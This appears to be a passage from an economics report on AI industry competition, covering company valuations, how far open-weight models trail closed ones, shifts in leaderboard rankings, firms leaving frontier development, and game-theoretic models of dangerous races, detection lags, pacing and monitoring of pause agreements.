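Many people in industry and government talk about a race, but that doesn't settle whether racing is in the developers' interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) separates what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Just as chess champions can play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, companies can hurry to build AI even if coming first isn't worth much to them.

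Whether there is one prize depends on what the companies hope to win. The market for today's models rewards several companies. But a company may believe that the first to build a much more powerful system will gain a lasting advantage. It would then see today's revenue as a way to pay for the race, and second place as worth little.

### Room for only one?

In late November 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company's value should reflect what investors expect it to earn after paying its future costs. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that investors expect the market to support at least two developers.

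High valuations for both companies could also fit a race that only one can survive. If the survivor would be worth $2.5 trillion and investors think Anthropic and OpenAI are equally likely to survive, each would be worth about $1.25 trillion today, even though one would end up with nothing. For epsilon-preemption, investors would have to know which company was ahead, and the other's value would have to collapse.

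As in the earlier race with luck, a large enough prize can keep a follower in the race however far behind it is. But the cost of competing has been rising quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. After another year at that pace, Anthropic would be spending about $160 billion annually, roughly twice what it would earn in a year at its November 2026 rate.

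Rising costs could reduce the number of firms that the prize can support, as they did in the example where two firms could each pay to go faster. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. There were many more open-weight developers.

### How far behind the followers are

On the day a company releases an open-weight model, one can look up when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time:

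| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind the closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These delays are measured from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have reached the same score earlier with an internal model. The gap also grows again after each release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because Moonshot had released nothing better in nearly a month.

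Other estimates are similar or longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on a trend fitted to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The forum post *how far behind are open models* estimates 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its main index and drew most of the index from private material, the gap in scores between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12.

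The gaps among the leading companies are much smaller. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 58 on the new index, OpenAI's scored 57, and Google's scored 50.

### Can a leader make sure of staying ahead?

Google's 8-point deficit lasted about a week. The order at the top then changed again, and also depended on who was measuring:

| Date in 2026 | Ranking | First place |
|---|---|---|
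| October 27 | Artificial Analysis index | Anthropic |
| November 1–7 | Artificial Analysis index | Google |
| November 9–15 | Arena, where people vote between unnamed models | Google |
| November 17 | Artificial Analysis index | Anthropic |
| November 26 | GDPx, a test of work in specialized fields | OpenAI |

The second row comes from Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026), and the third from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes Anthropic's return to first place, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's win.

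The best Chinese models were about 40 points behind Google's on Arena, which means a voter comparing them would choose Google's model about 56 percent of the time. A customer might hardly notice such a gap, or might accept it for a lower price.

Changes in the public rankings exaggerate how often the real lead changes. Suppose company A's internal models are always one month ahead of company B's, but each company releases a model only every four months. If B releases its model two months after A's, B will rank first publicly without having passed A internally. Outsiders know too little about internal models to tell how many of the ranking changes in 2026 happened this way.

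But some followers have clearly overtaken a leader. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI used it to pass Google. Arbel and Tokson also argue that a new product can help rivals even if its developer keeps the method secret. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Copying usually helps a follower stay close to the leader but not overtake it. The Epoch AI essay on followers considers a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power. Even if this developer learned the leader's methods on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the leader would have advanced further by then. The follower could also train on answers from the leader's models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with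 Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI guesses that this practice shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it.

A follower needs ideas of its own to pass the leader. Having little computing power may push it to try riskier and more efficient methods. But testing ideas takes computing power, and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. According to the essay, these companies will therefore probably make most of the important discoveries, though a breakthrough could still come from elsewhere.

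Even if no one overtakes the leader, its advantage shrinks unless it keeps improving. Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold in a year, so a task that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 a year later. The cost falls fastest at first, possibly because companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors match it.

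Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily favour followers. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A follower that matches a leader's older model at a lower price may therefore be undercut by the leader's newer one.

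Leaders may also gain an advantage that followers can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could keep training them on feedback from users. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers sees much less of that feedback.

### Who entered, who left and who stayed behind

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year no rival had a clearly better model. Mistral, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all started in 2023 anyway, so a visible lead was not enough to keep newcomers out. By March 2026, xAI was second on Arena, 8 points behind Anthropic and 14 ahead of OpenAI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic was also a follower in 2023, and by late 2026 it had more revenue than OpenAI.

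Other companies did stop trying to build the most capable models. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Company | When | What happened | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff, and Inflection turned to business customers | It had not found a way to make money from its chatbot |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of the team | Training its own models would have meant a lot more fundraising |
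| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired the founders, and the company began relying on other developers' models | Training the best models had become too expensive |
| Aleph Alpha | September 2024 | It moved to helping companies and governments use AI | Having a European model was not enough of a business |
| 01.AI | Early 2025 | It stopped training its largest models and later built products on DeepSeek's | Only very large companies could afford such training |
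| Apple | January 2026 | It chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its next models | Gemini was the most capable option |

Most of these companies cited a lack of money or a change of business as the reason. But investors are less willing to pay for a model that is already behind, so a rival's lead may have caused the shortage of money. 01.AI may be an example. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, cited the cost of the largest models, but the company rebuilt its business around DeepSeek's models after they proved better and were free to download.

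Apple's decision to stop competing is the clearest sign of a company deferring to a rival's better technology, because Apple could easily have paid for more research. But Apple was far behind rather than slightly behind. It also earns its money from devices and can buy AI from a supplier, so it didn't have to give up a prize when it dropped out.

None of these cases shows a company leaving the race because a rival was a few weeks ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired many of the researchers, who kept working on AI with far larger budgets.

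Several companies have kept developing models despite being well behind. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Zhipu released three models that scored 8 to 10 points below the best closed model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) records that Zhipu then released two more models by August. Meta responded to the poor reception of Llama 4 in April 2025 by spending more and hiring researchers from its rivals. By November 2026, it had the third-ranked model on Arena.

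The Chinese companies as a group are expanding too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI investment is still only 15 to 20 percent of the American level, but projects that it will double in 2026.

The delay before rivals learn of each other's progress doesn't explain why companies stay in the race this far behind. In the 1983 model with delayed news, a firm that can at most double its usual pace should give up once it trails by more than the work it normally does during one delay. Outsiders seem to learn about internal models within about four months, so a developer eight months behind should have quit if second place were worth nothing and it could only hope to catch up unseen. The fact that it keeps going suggests that it expects to earn something without leading, or hopes for a breakthrough.

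### Deterrence that leaves no trace

On the simplest reading of this record, small leads don't deter AI developers because the conditions for epsilon-preemption are missing. Followers earn revenue, investors think the prize is large, and nobody can be sure of staying ahead.

OpenAI's lead may also have deterred some companies from entering at all. As with patents, a company that decided not to compete would leave no model to count. The companies that did enter may be unusually optimistic, rich or good at research. The small number of closed-model providers is consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that few companies can afford to compete.

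Companies with plenty of money help to separate the effect of a rival's lead from the effect of cost. If the lead were the main obstacle, these companies should stay out too. Apple's choice of Gemini fits that prediction. But Amazon and Microsoft both began releasing their own large models after investing heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amazon was still releasing them in December 2026 while months behind. So a lead doesn't seem to consistently deter the richest companies. There is much less evidence about smaller firms, since the cost alone would be enough to keep them out.

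### If AI made a lead permanent

A third possibility is that preemption hasn't happened yet but would if AI began doing most AI research. The company with the best model could use it to build a better one sooner and pull further ahead. The Epoch AI essay predicts that this will matter within a few years, because the leading companies can run more copies of the best models. Their lead in capability could then grow even if their lead in computing power did not.

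Faster progress would make it harder for a developer that is behind to overtake the leader by luck. Suppose the capability of A's and B's models doubles every 12 months, and B is three months behind. If B has a breakthrough that doubles its capability at once, it gains 12 months and is now nine months ahead. If capability instead doubled every month, the same breakthrough would gain B only one month, leaving it two months behind, and B would need a much bigger breakthrough to get ahead.

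The same delay would also matter more. If capability doubles every 12 months, B has 84 percent of A's capability when it is three months behind. If capability doubles every month, B has only 12.5 percent. If a leader could use such an advantage to take most of the market or to keep rivals from catching up, AI development would have something like a finishing line. A lead of a few months could then be decisive, provided rivals knew about it.

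But if both companies speed up along the same path, B still reaches every level three months after A. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would do much more than preserve such a lead. They expect each improvement to be harder than the last, and think progress will ultimately depend on chips, factories and electricity, where the leader's rivals may be stronger. Competitors would then catch up once their own models could improve themselves.

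If the leader sells its best model, rivals can use it to speed up their own research and can train their own models on its answers. Keeping the model internal prevents both. The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping their strongest models internal is therefore relevant to whether a lead could last, although the companies discuss it for safety reasons.

By backward induction, a company would stop spending on the race today if it expected a lead to become permanent soon, was certain to be behind by then, and expected to earn nothing afterwards. The companies that are behind are raising money instead. They may think that they can still take the lead in time, that second place will still earn money, or that no lead will ever become permanent.

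## What does slow detection do when the race itself is dangerous?

Slow detection can keep firms racing when all of them would rather stop. In the races discussed so far, a follower that quit lost only the prize. But some technologies could cause a disaster that ruins every firm, including those that have quit. Avoiding it depends on firms stopping in time, so a firm that stops needs its rival to notice and stop too.

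### Where firms stop when they can see each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance at the same fixed speed until choosing to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, but this risk ends once both have stopped.

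A firm that continues for a moment raises all its future profits slightly but risks losing them all. If its rival stood still, the firm would stop once the disaster rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) matched or exceeded the rate at which its own progress raised its profits. Suppose its progress raises profits at 50 percent a year, while the disaster rate starts at 5 percent a year and doubles annually. The two rates are equal after 3.3 years.

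If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past this date in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose A stops after 3.3 years. B sees this and stops at once too, so A can end the danger by stopping. If A continued, it could gain no more than if B stood still, and even that gain would not be worth the risk.

This ceiling is still too high for the firms' own good. Suppose each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profits at 25 percent a year. When both advance, their profits rise at only 25 percent a year, so they would do best to stop together after 2.3 years, when the disaster rate reaches 25 percent. But at that point each firm can still gain by getting ahead, so the race lasts a year longer.

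The ceiling rises with the value of a lead. In an example where two firms divide a market, the ceiling is 1.0 units of time if they always split it evenly, 3.5 if a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 percent of the market, and 4.7 if that firm gets 88 percent. At 88 percent, one firm may stop early while the other continues alone for a while, though not as far as the ceiling.

### When nobody notices that a firm has stopped

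Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns only after a random lag that its rival has stopped. During the lag, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still racing.

In their example, the firms are already past the ceiling. Own progress raises profits at 50 percent a year and the rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent. The firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and disaster arrives after one year on average. Measured in years of current profit, A can expect:

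| What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| A stops, and B notices after a year on average and stops | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| A stops, and B never notices | 0.7 |

If the lag is long enough and B will race until it sees A stop, A does better to keep racing. The same is true for B, so racing forever is an equilibrium even though disaster is then certain. Both firms stopping now is also an equilibrium, because each would stop if it expected the other to.

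Racing forever is an equilibrium when the average lag is longer than

(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*)

where *λ* is the disaster rate, *α* the gain from own progress, *β* the loss from the rival's progress and *r* the discount rate. In the example, this is 15 years. Racing is worth so little that stopping pays even if the rival takes a decade to notice.

The limit is much shorter, about seven months, if the firms discount at 50 percent a year, the disaster rate is 60 percent a year and a rival's progress costs only 5 percent. Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous, because racing is then worth less.

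### Waiting for the other firm to stop first

When the lag is shorter than this limit, the firms in the example always stop eventually. But each would rather stop second, because the firm that stops second gains ground while its rival stands still.

A short lag makes this advantage small. If the average lag in the example is a month, stopping second instead of first is worth about as much as a month of joint racing costs, so it makes no sense to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most of the same order as the lag. That bound can still be many times the lag. With an average lag of a week, their formula guarantees only that the firms' expected overshoot in the example is less than about five months.

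Faster detection can also backfire if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Two willing firms could both stop at an agreed moment, or one could stop first and wait for the other to follow. A shorter detection lag helps the firm that stops first, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it makes an agreed stop harder to sustain, because a firm loses little by racing on until it has confirmed that its rival stopped.

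Suppose that in the same example, each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop:

| Average lag | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Willing firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 7 to 28 months | Both always race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so two willing firms may stop |

With a lag of one month, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 38 percent. Shortening the lag from three years to one would eliminate any chance that they stop, but shortening it to one month would make stopping possible again.

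With these numbers, the harmful middle range exists only when firms think there is about a 7 to 12 percent chance that their rival is willing to stop. If they trust each other more, faster detection doesn't have this drawback.

AI developers' public statements suggest more trust than that. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, so a rival might not give them much weight.

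### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster can happen only while the most advanced technology is ahead of it. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together at the speed of safety research.

In the equilibrium with pacing, a leader that is somewhat ahead of safety research may pause and let the follower catch up, after which both hold back. In the 1983 models, by contrast, a leader uses its lead to drive the follower out. Waiting makes sense only if the follower will slow down once it catches up, since otherwise the leader would give up its lead for only a short period of safety.

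Fudenberg and Koh also study a release lag, during which a firm's new technology stays hidden inside the company, earning nothing and creating no risk. A firm can therefore race in secret while its rival is still pacing.

Suppose own progress raises profits at a rate of 2 per unit of time, the rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the discount rate is 3. Safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the disaster rate is 0.75 whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both firms pace forever, each expects

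1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4

where *g* is the speed of safety research. If both race from the start, each expects

1 / (*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*) = 1 / 2.75 = 0.364

so both would rather pace. But if A races in secret, B keeps pacing for a time *L*, the release lag, and then races forever. The value to A is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.25*L*)) / 2.25 + e^(−2.25*L*) / 2.75

where the first term covers the period before B finds out and the second covers everything after. With no lag, *B* is 0.364 and cheating doesn't pay. As the lag grows, *B* rises toward 0.444, the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. It reaches 0.4 when the lag is 0.27, so pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than that.

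The limit depends heavily on the disaster rate:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

Faster safety research also helps. With a disaster rate of 0.75, pacing would survive at any lag if safety research advanced at 70 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent. Firms that can't see inside each other's laboratories might therefore still make pacing work by speeding up safety research.

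The example can't settle whether today's delays are too long, because the limit of 0.27 could represent different lengths of time. If one unit of time is a year, the limit is just over three months, which falls within the range of six weeks to four months estimated earlier for internal AI models. But the firms would then be discounting the future at 300 percent a year. If a unit is ten years, they discount at a more plausible 30 percent a year, and the limit is 2.7 years.

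A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint either. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that expects its rival to race may have no better option.

### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

An earlier model led to the opposite conclusion about information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses once how careful to be, and more care means lower performance. The best performer always wins, but the less careful it was, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. If the teams are strong enough rivals, knowing more about one another's capabilities makes a disaster more likely.

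Suppose two teams care only about winning safely. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. It chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The average risk depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses | Average risk of disaster |
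|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | The leader's safety level equals its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, the follower is willing to cut its safety level to zero. To win, the leader must then keep its own safety level no higher than its lead. If it is 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90 percent. If it is at least 1 ahead, it can be completely safe and still win.

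A tiny lead is decisive here, as it is in epsilon-preemption, but the follower stays in the race because it loses nothing by doing so. If staying meant a large loss and the leader could respond to whatever the follower did, the follower would have reason to drop out, which would leave the leader free to be careful.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model of two competing states, state *i* wins with probability

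e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *k*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are the two states' performance and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 2, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55 percent of the time. If *m* is 10, it wins 73 percent of the time, and if *m* is 100, it almost always wins.

When small leads count for more, states have more reason to cut corners on safety. Two states that know they are equally capable and care only about winning each choose a safety level of 2/*m*, or 1 if that is lower. They are completely safe when *m* is 2, but the risk of disaster is 80 percent when *m* is 10.

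Public information has two effects in this model. States that learn they are close cut back on safety, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the second effect is stronger. They cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

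An extension of the model relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state has less reason to take precautions when part of the benefit depends on what its rival does.

A wide gap isn't always safer, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when the rivals are not very hostile but raises it when they are very hostile. According to the abstract of that work, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are moderately hostile, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

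### Why the models disagree about information

The results differ mainly because firms can respond to what they learn in some models but not in others. In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each competitor chooses its safety level once. If it knows its rival's capability, it can work out how much safety its position in the race allows, but it can't reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms watch each other over time. A firm can hold back on condition that its rival does the same, and a shorter detection lag makes that condition easier to enforce.

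The two sets of models also concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is may encourage a company to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped may persuade it to stop as well. The same measurement can reveal both. A published test score that shows a company has kept to an agreed pace also shows how close its rivals are. Publishing the score could make the race more dangerous if the companies have no agreement and a small lead is decisive, but safer if each would slow down in response to the other.

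### Why quitting doesn't protect a firm

A firm that leaves an ordinary race avoids further losses, but it can't escape a disaster caused by a rival. This gives it a reason to compete even for something it expects to regret.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster would cost it 400, and the winner has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is then 70 − 120 = −50, so the firm would prefer that nobody won. But if its rival is going to finish anyway, the firm expects to lose 120 by staying out. It expects to lose only 85 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Even if its entry raised the chance of disaster to 35 percent, it would expect to lose 107.5, still less than by staying out.

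Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find this pattern when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the industry's resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

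Each additional firm makes this race riskier for everyone, so a small lead that drove the other firms out would make it safer. But the shared danger weakens the usual reason for leaving.

In this model, giving firms more resources always speeds up the race, but it can make the outcome safer or more dangerous depending on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. A firm can also benefit from credibly promising to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. UChicago Harris suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development.

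### How long a leader can afford to wait

A leader that slows down alone has limited time before its rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates this time for two countries in an illustrative scenario, using several figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and copying the leader.

If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Copying provides 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. If its research speed is constant, the time it needs is

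*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the start. A follower that relied only on its own research would catch up in six months in Gan's scenario.

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it keeps moving at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the scenario, this takes only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed and less than 1 percent of its computing power, because progress rises much more slowly than computing power. But the lead still shrinks, which leaves less time to respond if the follower speeds up.

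Even if both countries pause, their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

Gan calculates that, with the chosen costs and benefits, it would remain worthwhile for both countries to pay for enough monitoring for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means an agreement could never start. A 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unattractive.

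These dates depend on what counts as winning. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly overtakes a paused leader still doesn't reach the final milestone first, because the leader is much faster once it restarts. Cheating benefits the follower only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself.

Two equally advanced countries have even less time to respond, because a country that cheats takes the lead at once. If the smallest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. With Gan's figures, equal rivals can start an agreement only if no lead shorter than 6.9 months is decisive. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement can last just over a year.
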